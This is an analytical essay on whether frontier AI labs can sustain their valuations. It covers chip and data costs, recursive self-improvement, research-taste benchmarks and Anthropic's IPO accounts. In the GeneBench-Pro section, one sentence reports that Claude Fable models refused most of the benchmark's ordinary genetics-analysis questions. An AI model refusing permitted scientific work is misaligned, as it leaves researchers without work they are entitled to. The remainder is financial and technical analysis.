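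The chip designer Broadcom has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom backs. They wanted 8.5% on a smaller portion that Broadcom doesn't back and that will be repaid last. Neither rate suggests they thought a default was likely. But lenders only need Anthropic to meet its payments, while someone who buys shares at a $965 billion valuation needs it to become far more profitable.

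A lab in trouble could save money by training fewer models, but that would let rivals catch up. While chips remain scarce, it could also rent out computing power it no longer needed. That would work less well if the whole industry had overestimated demand, because every lab would be trying to do it at once.

### Making chips

Ho sees two difficult ways out of the race. The first is for the labs to build their own chips and weaken Nvidia's power to set prices. In his formula, cheaper chips would both raise the gross margin and reduce the cost of training.

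Google has gone furthest in developing its own AI chips, called TPUs, which it has worked on for about a decade. *The Warring States Period* credits them with giving Google a significant advantage in computing power. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Anthropic also leases systems that use Google's TPUs, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia but reliant on a supplier that sells competing models. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would design chips with Broadcom, with the first due in the second half of 2026. A new chip takes years of work and large orders to pay off, and Broadcom will also want a profit.

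A lab with its own chip would still have to buy memory. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Only a few companies, including Micron, make it.

### Selling applications

The second way out is to sell finished products as well as access to models. Roytburg's article cites SpaceX's purchase of the AI coding tool Cursor as an example, though it misidentifies the buyer ("Meta buying Cursor"). The Decoder reports that two trading days after its IPO, SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion in shares for Cursor's maker, Anysphere. The deal closed on 14 August, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*.

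The corrected example still supports Ho's point, because SpaceX owns the AI lab xAI and wanted Cursor to help it catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding. Paying in shares also makes sense for a company that suspects its shares are overvalued, since the seller then bears part of the loss if their price falls.

Anthropic instead built its own application, the coding agent Claude Code. Its launch in February 2025 put Anthropic in direct competition with Cursor, one of its main customers (Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*). Cloutier and colleagues report that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion of annualised revenue since the tool's general release in May 2025. That figure covers the whole company, but they attribute much of the growth to Anthropic's early success in combining a model with a product. That combination was also one of their reasons for still using Claude when Kimi scored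 higher.

Applications therefore look like the more promising option for now. People who have built their work habits around a product are less likely to leave when a cheaper model appears. OpenAI seems to be moving in this direction, since Friar said she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. But labs that sell applications compete with companies that buy their models, which gives those companies a good reason to try Kimi or Qwen.

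### Why Nvidia and Micron gain

The chipmakers Ho named as winners can profit whichever lab comes out ahead. The labs' fear of falling behind reduces their profits but also keeps them ordering chips. For at least one week in August, Nvidia could raise its prices while its customers were cutting theirs. Server makers said that the price of Nvidia's main systems was rising by about 17%, according to The Signal (2026), a newsletter citing The Information. On the same day, OpenAI reported an 82% fall in the cost of completing a coding task with its models.

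The chipmakers also have many customers besides the frontier labs, which probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been doubling about every nine months.

Even so, Nvidia and Micron are less secure than Ho's remark suggests. If the labs succeed in making their own chips, Nvidia will lose sales, though Micron may not. If investors stop funding the labs, both companies will lose orders. Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds financing new data centres could be vulnerable if token prices fall. Nvidia is also an investor in OpenAI, so it would lose if OpenAI's valuation fell.

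## The technical argument: self-improvement, checkable tasks and training data

Recursive self-improvement could let a lab escape the race Ho describes. The lab with the best model would also have the best researchers, because they would be copies of that model, and it could run as many as its chips allowed. Its lead might then grow instead of shrinking, and it could charge high prices for longer.

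Investors can pay for the possibility of recursive self-improvement without thinking it likely. Suppose OpenAI would be worth $5 trillion with it and $426 billion without it. The lower figure is the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion after Ho's 50% fall. The full $852 billion is then a fair price for anyone who puts the chance of self-improvement at a little over 9%. Someone who puts it at 2% should pay only about $520 billion. The $5 trillion figure is invented, but with any payoff that large, the valuation is very sensitive to opinions about how AI research works.

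The payoff also depends on one lab keeping the advantage to itself. An investor's essay, *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*, argues that scarce computing power may stop any lab from getting far ahead before 2028. It adds that a breakthrough kept inside one company, combined with AI building better AI, could make that company dominant. If several labs automated their research at about the same time, they would all advance faster, but none would necessarily pull ahead.

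### Dwarkesh Patel's argument

Roytburg describes Dwarkesh Patel's optimism as a bet on recursive self-improvement, but Patel's original post, *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, doesn't mention it. Patel, who gave himself two hours to write the post, argues from the labs' revenue and the supply of chips.

Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, while the labs' computing power had been growing about threefold. If both trends continued, Anthropic would reach $1 trillion of revenue by the end of 2027 and would earn more than three times as much from each unit of computing power. Patel thought this could happen if the labs earned higher margins, shifted computing power from research to inference, or passed on the cost of more expensive computing power.

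All three were already happening to some extent. Patel put Anthropic's margin at 40% in 2025 and probably above 80% for its Fable models in 2026. But margins have little room left to rise. At 80%, a lab takes in $5 for every $1 it spends serving customers. To take in 3.3 times as much for the same spending, it would need a margin of about 94%, which Patel found hard to believe. He also thought the labs would resist moving much more computing power to inference, since that would amount to admitting that training better models was no longer worth the money. In August Patel interviewed Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, partly about labs moving computing power the other way, from inference to research.

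By July the spot price of computing power, which customers pay for short-term rental, had risen more than 40% since February. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 AI chips, about twice the spot price. Patel thought prices could rise much further. If one Nvidia H100 chip could do the work of a human software engineer, at current wages it should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the spot price.

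Chip makers can't respond quickly. Patel broke the threefold yearly growth in computing power into 1.4-fold from better chips, 1.2-fold from new factories and 1.8-fold from shifting factory capacity from phones and other devices to AI. He expected the last source to reach its limit by the end of 2027, when AI would be using 86% of one advanced type of production.

Patel's most direct challenge to Ho is that expensive computing power favors the best model. Suppose a good model needs one hour on an H100 to finish a job and a weaker model needs two. The good model saves the customer $2 of computing if an H100 costs $2 an hour, but $20 if it costs $20 an hour, and the model's owner can charge for much of that saving. When computing is expensive, cheap rivals would therefore find it harder to undercut the leader or afford the chips to catch up.

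Patel admitted that there was "no deep reason" for the revenue trend to continue, and it has since slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that compounds to about 4.4-fold a year. If computing power still triples each year, revenue per unit of it needs to rise by only about half, so there is much less reason to expect prices to soar.

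Readers of the post raised other problems. One pointed out that a chip can earn an engineer's salary only while engineers are still paid that much, and suggested that the $250,000 could fall to $50,000 once coding agents took over. The same reader noted that smarter software does not speed up human drug trials. Another thought that cheap Chinese models undermined the whole analysis.

The labs rent most of their computing power, so they also face higher costs when it is expensive. Unless they had fixed their rental prices in advance, much of the extra revenue would go to the owners and makers of the chips. Patel could therefore be right about prices, and Ho could still be right that Nvidia and Micron were better placed than the labs.

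### Research taste

Ho told Roytburg that a lack of "research taste" holds research back, and that more intelligence will not supply it. By taste he meant the ability to propose good experiments and recognise which results matter. "You can't reason your way to phenomena," he said. Scientists have to observe them, and someone has to decide where to look.

Experiments use a lot of expensive computing power. If a lab can afford to run only ten of the thousand experiments a model suggests each day, the model is of limited use unless it can also pick the right ten.

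Some people who are far more optimistic than Ho make a similar distinction. In *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that everything was in place to automate the engineering side of building AI. He thought that whether models could also supply the creative ideas depended on further scaling. He did not expect a model to train its own successor from start to finish in 2026, but thought it could happen within a year or two, perhaps first with a model well below the frontier.

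### What the labs reported

AI can write most of a lab's code without taking over its research. Pouladian's *The bottleneck migrates* quotes the Anthropic Institute as saying that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. The institute also wrote that "we are not there yet" on recursive self-improvement, but that it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

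OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in its November safety assessment, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It gave the model a higher rating, "Critical", for hacking. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach "High" for self-improvement. These ratings are judgements about what a model could do and don't measure how much faster OpenAI's research is going.

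Anthropic's IPO filing in October is better evidence of what investors are paying for. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes from it that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", the company's term for recursive self-improvement. By his account, Anthropic also warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not close the loop. Ho had already described this bet, based on eight months of conversations at a different lab, and his description seems accurate.

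The bet may not pay off, but the labs' own timetables run well past 2026. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for autonomous AI researchers by March 2028. The Anthropic Institute's admission that AI has not reached that point is therefore only weak evidence for Ho.

### Tests of choosing experiments

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) is the most direct test of Ho's claim. It took 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories and gave five AI agents the evidence the scientists had at the time. Each agent had to commit to the next step. The study then compared its answer with the laboratory's decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

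The agents were better at reading evidence than at deciding what to do about it. They met 47% of the criteria that required identifying something, but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. The best agent scored 9% on experiment design. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

In one task, a compound had set off an unusually strong early signal in dying cells, and nobody had tested whether the signal was causing the deaths. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to test this but ranked it second. The authors ran GPT-6 Astra again with one added sentence: "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." Its score rose from 4 out of 20 to 15. The authors gave Astra similar hints on four other decisions that every agent had got wrong, and it got the main decision right each time.

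Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. This is a problem for Ho's argument, because a modest amount of training might also fix a weakness that a one-sentence hint can fix. But the people who wrote the hints already knew the answers, and knowing where to look is a large part of what Ho means by taste.

The low scores warrant caution. The authors reworked any task that a model passed too easily, ran each agent only once per task, and counted the laboratory's choice as correct even though another experiment might have been just as good. Their company, Gamow Labs, also sells this kind of data, as Ho plans to.

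OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has improved on related work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that it set a record on the Vals Science Index, in which models interpret biological data and run experiments to work out how a simulated system behaves. But OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether the model could think up new biological threats, and they found it weak. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes their verdict that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways.

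All this evidence comes from biology, whereas recursive self-improvement would have to happen in AI research. Cells take weeks to grow, but a computer can run many small AI experiments in a day and measure each result. A lab might make up for poor taste by running many trials, as long as small experiments predict the results of large ones. Ho's denial is therefore less well supported for AI research than for the field he worked in.

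### Why checkable tasks come first

Ho thinks easily checked tasks come first, while other work is "still stuck", in Roytburg's paraphrase. This follows from how reinforcement learning works. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader can't tell a good attempt from a bad one, the model either learns nothing or learns to do whatever a bad grader rewards.

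Graders for programming tasks take little work to create. Kourabi and Patel write that the SWE-rebench project started with about 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to public software. It kept a change only if some of the software's tests failed beforehand, all of those tests passed afterwards, and the change broke nothing that had worked. That left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the total. A computer can grade an answer to any of them by running the tests. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used a similar number of tasks, 24,667, to train its V3.2 model.

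OpenAI made large gains with o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, though it built them all on the same underlying model, GPT-4o. Kourabi and Patel write that for about 18 months, the company's gains came from reinforcement learning and other training added on top of that model.

Most work doesn't come with tests, so one approach is to record what a good professional does and train the model to copy it. Ho, quoted by The Decoder, objects that even after watching a person take a "golden path", it is hard to know whether other paths "produce good or bad outcomes". Suppose a biologist chooses one of ten possible experiments, spends six months on it and finds a useful drug. The record doesn't include results for the other nine, so if a model proposes one of them, there is no way to tell from the record whether that choice is better or worse.

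Reilly and colleagues face this problem because they treat the laboratory's decision as the right answer, so an agent with better judgement than the laboratory would lose marks for making a better decision.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for that model and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on many of the same tests. The last column below shows the new model's gain as a share of the gap between the old score and 100%.

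| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 78.5% | 100% | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
| HealthBench Professional (medical advice) | 60.5% | 63.4% | 7% |
| GeneBench-Pro (genetic data analysis) | 32.3% | 37.1% | 7% |
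| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1% |

This is roughly the pattern Ho described. GeneBench-Pro doesn't quite fit, since a computer grades its answers too. Having large numbers of similar tasks to train on probably matters more than computer grading, which is close to Ho's diagnosis of a data shortage.

A single comparison can mislead, though, because the measured gain can change with the questions. OpenAI reported that on an internal version of MedChemBench, a test of early drug research, the score rose only from 47.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 49.3% for GPT-6 Astra. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5% Score* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored less than 59% and GPT-6 Astra 83.3% on a later version with 99 cases, a gain of more than 24 points.

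### The Riemann hypothesis and professional work

The most famous result that fits Ho's pattern is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions this proof, which was obtained using Claude in November 2026. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859.

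The proof required more than checking. Lean can reject a bad step, but a person or program still has to decide which intermediate results are worth proving, and mathematicians call that taste too. The proof suggests that models can develop good judgement about where to look when they get reliable feedback. Ho's argument then depends on how many other fields can provide such feedback.

Models have also improved at work without a single right answer. Kourabi and Patel describe GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks such as preparing a tax return or a set of slides. GPT-5.2, by now an old model, tied or won 71% of the time. Experts can grade this kind of work, though slowly and at high cost, so "slower and more expensive to improve" is more accurate than "stuck".

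### Adam Hunt and Tom Zahavy

Adam Hunt, the Cambridge researcher whose view The Decoder compares with Ho's, goes further than Ho in thinking that some skills, including language quality and simple logic, have stopped improving or even got worse while programming and mathematics advance. He says that early language models seemed generally capable because their makers had trained them on a broad range of text, and that reinforcement learning then improved the few skills that had good rewards and data. He was only about 40% confident, and says that combining specialised models into something more general could prove him wrong.

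Later results have made Hunt's view harder to defend, at least for logic. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently models learn to solve unfamiliar puzzle-like environments. The best Claude model in the same table scored 30.2%. OpenAI reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. These puzzles are easy to grade, so the results weaken Ho's claim less than Hunt's.

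Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind offers a deeper reason for the unevenness in a position paper, "LLMs can't jump". He distinguishes deduction, which works out what follows from known rules, from induction, which finds patterns in examples, and abduction, which invents a cause that would explain an observation. Zahavy argues that language models are good at deduction and induction but fail at creative abduction, where nobody has yet described the cause in words.

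That would explain why a model can prove theorems and still propose dull experiments. Zahavy suggests giving language models a simulated world in which they can act and see what would have happened if they had acted differently. The argument resembles Ho's complaint about the golden path, and it implies that the limit applies to today's language models but perhaps not to AI research as a whole. A lab that built such a simulator could still reach recursive self-improvement.

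### GeneBench-Pro

At OpenAI, Ho had already tried to measure research taste with GeneBench-Pro. He and Li built it from their earlier test, *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026), by dropping three of its 103 problems, redesigning 54 and adding 29. The 129 problems cover areas such as inherited disease, drug response, cancer and forensic DNA. Eleven outside experts between them reviewed 82 of the problems.

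Each problem gives an AI agent a short question, some messy data files and standard scientific software, and the agent has to work out the method itself. It faces 3 to 13 decisions, typically 6, where a plausible mistake leads to a wrong final answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), the reviewers thought a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark paper from other researchers, gives the estimate as 10 to 40 hours.

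In one problem, a couple wants to know their risk of having a child with a recessive disease, which requires both parents to carry a faulty gene. One partner has tested negative, but the test misses some carriers. The agent must first decide which measurements show a real fault, because some harmless features look like one. It must then notice that the test misses one type of fault more often in people of African ancestry. Finally, it must estimate the other partner's risk from a full list of people, although only some of them have test results and those people are not typical of the list. The correct answers are a 3.96% chance that the partner who tested negative is a carrier and a 0.277% chance that a pregnancy is affected.

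Li and Ho invented the data for every problem, so they know the true causes behind it. This avoids the golden path problem, because they can try the plausible wrong analyses, confirm that each gives a clearly different answer, and adjust the problem if one doesn't. A computer then marks each final answer right or wrong, allowing for small numerical differences.

Li and Ho report these pass rates, with each model at its best setting:

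| Model | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 4.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 46% of the problems on every attempt. The models often noticed that something was wrong with the data but continued with an analysis that ignored it. Similarly, the agents in *LabBench* designed the right experiment but ranked it second. Lex Flagel of the genomics company Gencove, who reviewed some of the problems, thought the agents "aren't cautious enough about data issues".

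But scores were rising fast. When OpenAI began work on the original GeneBench, its best model scored below 5%. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that at this pace models might master the new test by the end of the year. That now looks too optimistic, since GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, scored 37.1%. The same table gives GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3%, up from 28.7% in the June paper, so OpenAI presumably changed the test or how it ran it, which may explain part of the apparent progress since June. OpenAI left out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refused most of the questions.

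GeneBench-Pro also covers only half of what Ho means by taste, because the agent interprets data that somebody has already collected and never chooses an experiment. *OmicsBench* (2026) points out another limit: the agent receives the whole problem in one request and gets no feedback along the way. A working scientist who got a strange result would show it to a colleague for feedback.

In the table, the cheap Chinese models that worry Ho did about as well as GPT-5.2, which was three generations behind OpenAI's best model. OpenAI notes that the gap was much larger than the models' coding scores would suggest. Ho's financial argument would be weaker if the next gains come from judgement-heavy work, because the frontier labs might be able to keep their lead, and charge for it, longer than they can in programming.

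### The forecast of $100 billion

The Decoder gives no end date for Ho's forecast that the labs will spend more than $100 billion on data. Spread over five years, that spending would average more than $20 billion a year.

The market in early 2026 was much smaller. Kourabi and Patel put the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers, at over $1.4 billion. Most labs stopped using Scale after Meta absorbed much of it, because they did not want Meta to see what data they were buying. Surge, the leading independent supplier, was taking in close to $1 billion a year. Firms such as Mercor and Handshake find doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write tasks and marking schemes. More than 35 young companies sell training environments, and most have fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers.

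Labs train agents to click and type on working copies of websites. Each copy costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Even 500 would cost only $10 million. Ho's kind of data would cost more. If a problem like those in GeneBench-Pro cost $10,000 to make, a set as large as DeepSeek's coding collection would cost about $250 million. The labs would need to buy 400 such sets to spend $100 billion.

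The labs can afford $20 billion a year between them. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, so the extra spending would be modest by comparison. It would still hurt profits. If four labs split it equally, each would pay $5 billion a year, a sixth of what Ho's $1 trillion lab with $100 billion of revenue can spend on everything besides serving customers.

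It is less clear whether the labs would buy the data from outsiders. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI spends the most, but it is building its own data team to avoid paying suppliers' margins. Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, probably to make them compete and lower their prices. Some suppliers are trying to get models to write the marking schemes, which would reduce the need for expensive professionals. A lab that buys an environment can also reuse it for later models without paying again.

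A data seller can also weaken a customer's lead by selling to its competitors. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Chinese labs, including Moonshot, and that such training environments greatly helped Kimi K2 Thinking. If the same happens with scientific judgement, the gap on GeneBench-Pro may close as the gap in coding did.

Ho plans to start with datasets for complex analysis in bioinformatics, which he worked on at OpenAI. His second product would cover everyday laboratory work, such as interpreting researchers' photographs of their experiments. He then wants to move into chemistry, materials science, healthcare and general office work.

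Ho already has competitors in his first fields. Gamow Labs offers to produce tasks like those in *LabBench* "at scale". In November OpenAI published its own 100 tasks on routine laboratory work, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. This confirms that the labs care about the problem Ho picked, but also shows that OpenAI, his most obvious customer, can build such tasks without him.

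If Ho's datasets work, they will help teach models the research taste he says they lack and bring recursive self-improvement closer. His technical case for lower valuations therefore depends on this training being slow or expensive. There appears to be no public record of his company having a product, funding or a customer by early December.

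## What the labs' accounts showed in autumn 2026

When Ho posted his advice in July, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published accounts, so he had to argue from round numbers. Anthropic released its IPO prospectus on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A prospectus must include audited annual accounts, but the 2026 figures are interim and unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

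### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and slightly more than that in the first quarter of 2026. It took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter. Revenue for the first nine months was 13 times that of the same period in 2025.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
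|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 132% | Loss of $1.7 billion | −13% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | Profit of $974 million | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | Loss of $567 million | 15% |

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and charitable donations. The first quarter's growth rate and operating loss come from subtracting other reported figures.

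Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic, First Read* that it was the first quarter in which revenue rose by fewer dollars than in the quarter before, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion. Revenue still grew 47%, a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year. But Sacra estimates that annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, an increase of 23% in about three months. At that rate, revenue would grow 2.3-fold in a year.

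Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks the slowdown could mean that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation, but also that exponential growth could continue. Mowshowitz puts more weight on a few months in which Claude did badly compared with OpenAI's models, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. If he is right, the slowdown is an example of what Ho described, a lab losing sales when its lead disappears, although the rival was another expensive frontier lab rather than a cheap imitator.

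Price cuts had a small effect on revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher. Ramp's average token price fell much more, by 41%, but that average also falls when customers switch to a cheaper model, and the $600 million may not include the effect of switching.

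Most of the growth came from customers Anthropic already had. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million in the past year, and the top five provided about a quarter of revenue. Customers rarely increase their spending ninefold on something they don't find useful. But a few large customers can also cut back quickly, as some of Ramp's did in August.

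Some of Anthropic's revenue may also not last because it came from customers the company later found to be breaking its usage policies. Anthropic estimates that these customers accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue this year, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

### Why Anthropic reported a $104 billion loss

Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, yet Mowshowitz calls the company profitable. The disagreement is mostly about which measure to use. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports an operating loss of only $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion over the same nine months.

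Nearly all of the difference comes from convertible notes, a form of debt that the lender can exchange for shares. Amazon holds notes that convert into a fixed 1.84 billion Anthropic shares. Until they convert, Anthropic counts them as debt and regularly updates their estimated value, which rises with the share price. Anthropic has to record any increase as a loss because it owes more on paper.

Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026) that Amazon's 1.84 billion shares would be worth $136.2 billion at $74 a share and $152.8 billion at $83, the IPO price. The $9 rise adds $16.6 billion to the value of Amazon's claim. Anthropic pays none of that, and Amazon gets the same number of shares either way.

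Revaluing the notes accounted for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half, and for most of the $23.3 billion loss in the third quarter. The amounts are estimates. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

The new shares from the notes will leave everyone else with a smaller part of the company. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Amazon's shares from the notes would be about a tenth of Anthropic. But Anthropic accepted this dilution when it agreed the number of shares, and Mowshowitz regards the notes as "de facto converted" already. The $104 billion loss is not evidence for Ho's claim. It grew because investors thought Anthropic was worth more, and if the share price had fallen, the same accounting would have produced a gain.

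The operating result is more useful. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half, despite a profitable second quarter, and another loss in the third quarter. It attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power bought under short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. The donation charge used no cash, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion for the quarter. It would be too generous to exclude pay in shares as well, because it dilutes shareholders.

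The accounts look best when measured by cash flow. Nolan reports that Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier. Cash flow was higher than profit partly because some expenses, such as pay in shares, reduce profit without using cash, and probably also because customers had paid early or Anthropic had not yet paid some of its bills.

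Operating cash flow also leaves out spending on buildings and equipment. This will matter more if Anthropic carries out the plan for its own data centres described in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

For now Anthropic has plenty of money. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion left. By the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line, and it raised more in its November IPO.

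### What serving customers and research cost

Ho assumed a gross margin of 80%, and the first-half figures suggest that this was reasonable, at least for computing costs. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in that period. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of that spending went on serving customers. That is under $3 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, so the gross margin would be at least 81% if computing were the only cost.

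The true gross margin is probably lower. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors note that Anthropic records these sales gross, counting the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost. A hypothetical 20% cut would take nearly 10 percentage points off the margin.

Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) had estimated a gross margin of only 44% for the second quarter. The gap may exist because PitchBook counted computing used for research as a direct cost. Subtracting all of Anthropic's computing costs, including those for research, from first-half revenue leaves a similar margin of 45%.

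Anthropic's accounts support Ho's point that serving customers is only part of a lab's costs. The company spent about $6 billion in the first half, or roughly 37% of revenue, on computing that did not serve customers, mostly for research and development.

The accounts give less support to Ho's fear that revenue never quite catches up with training costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure was nearly five times what it had been a year earlier, but its revenue was 12 times as high. The company had no quarterly operating profit in 2025, but by the second quarter of 2026 its revenue covered the cost of training, research and everything else. The change came from growth in sales, since Anthropic kept raising its budget throughout.

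This progress stalled in the third quarter. Total operating expenses rose 65%, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Without the donation charge, they rose about 47%, the same as revenue. When a lab's costs and revenue grow at the same rate, its profit margin doesn't improve, which is close to Ho's picture of running to stay in place. But this evidence comes from a single, unusual quarter.

The quarter was unusual because short-term contracts made up about half of Anthropic's computing bill of nearly $10 billion. Anthropic said that this capacity cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If long-term contracts for the same capacity had been a third cheaper, Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion by using them, three times its operating loss.

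So the loss came partly from the lab having too little computing power under contract, rather than from customers leaving for Kimi or Qwen. That fits Ho's view that chip sellers were doing best. It also fits Dwarkesh Patel's prediction that scarce computing power would become more expensive, although in this quarter the lab paid the extra cost.

### The $900 billion of commitments

Anthropic has responded to expensive short-term computing by signing long-term contracts. The 2 November amendment listed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

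About half of the total, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion in revenue a year and spend about $40 billion on computing.

That leaves $381 billion for the following three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year. To keep computing costs at the same share of revenue as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of around $200 billion a year. Williams similarly concludes that annual revenue has to reach the hundreds of billions. To reach $200 billion, revenue would have to grow 2.5-fold from Sacra's October estimate of $80 billion, which would take a little over a year at the pace Sacra measured between July and October.

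If revenue stayed at $80 billion instead, Anthropic would owe $37 billion a year more for computing than it took in from customers. The $131 billion it had on hand would cover that gap for about three and a half years, not counting the cost of staff.

Anthropic would not have to honour every contract in full. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of the total. The contracts with SpaceX, for example, can be ended with 90 days' notice. The remaining commitments, worth more than $680 billion, are harder to escape.

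PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes estimates that Anthropic's value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue didn't keep up, according to MarketWatch. He seems fairly relaxed about the risk, since a drop of about 11% looks small for a company that would have bought far more computing power than it could use.

The commitments are the best support in the prospectus for Ho's remark that a slight miscalculation can decide whether a lab survives, since they are now many times Anthropic's revenue. But "slight" is probably too strong. Anthropic has cash and the right to leave some contracts, so it could survive a forecast that was wrong by a year or so, although its shareholders could still lose a lot.

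### What a $1.5 trillion valuation requires

Before the IPO, Anthropic was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. In Ho's formula, at 20 times profit, a valuation of $1.5 trillion requires $75 billion of yearly profit. That is more than Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter, so the valuation makes sense only as a forecast of future profit.

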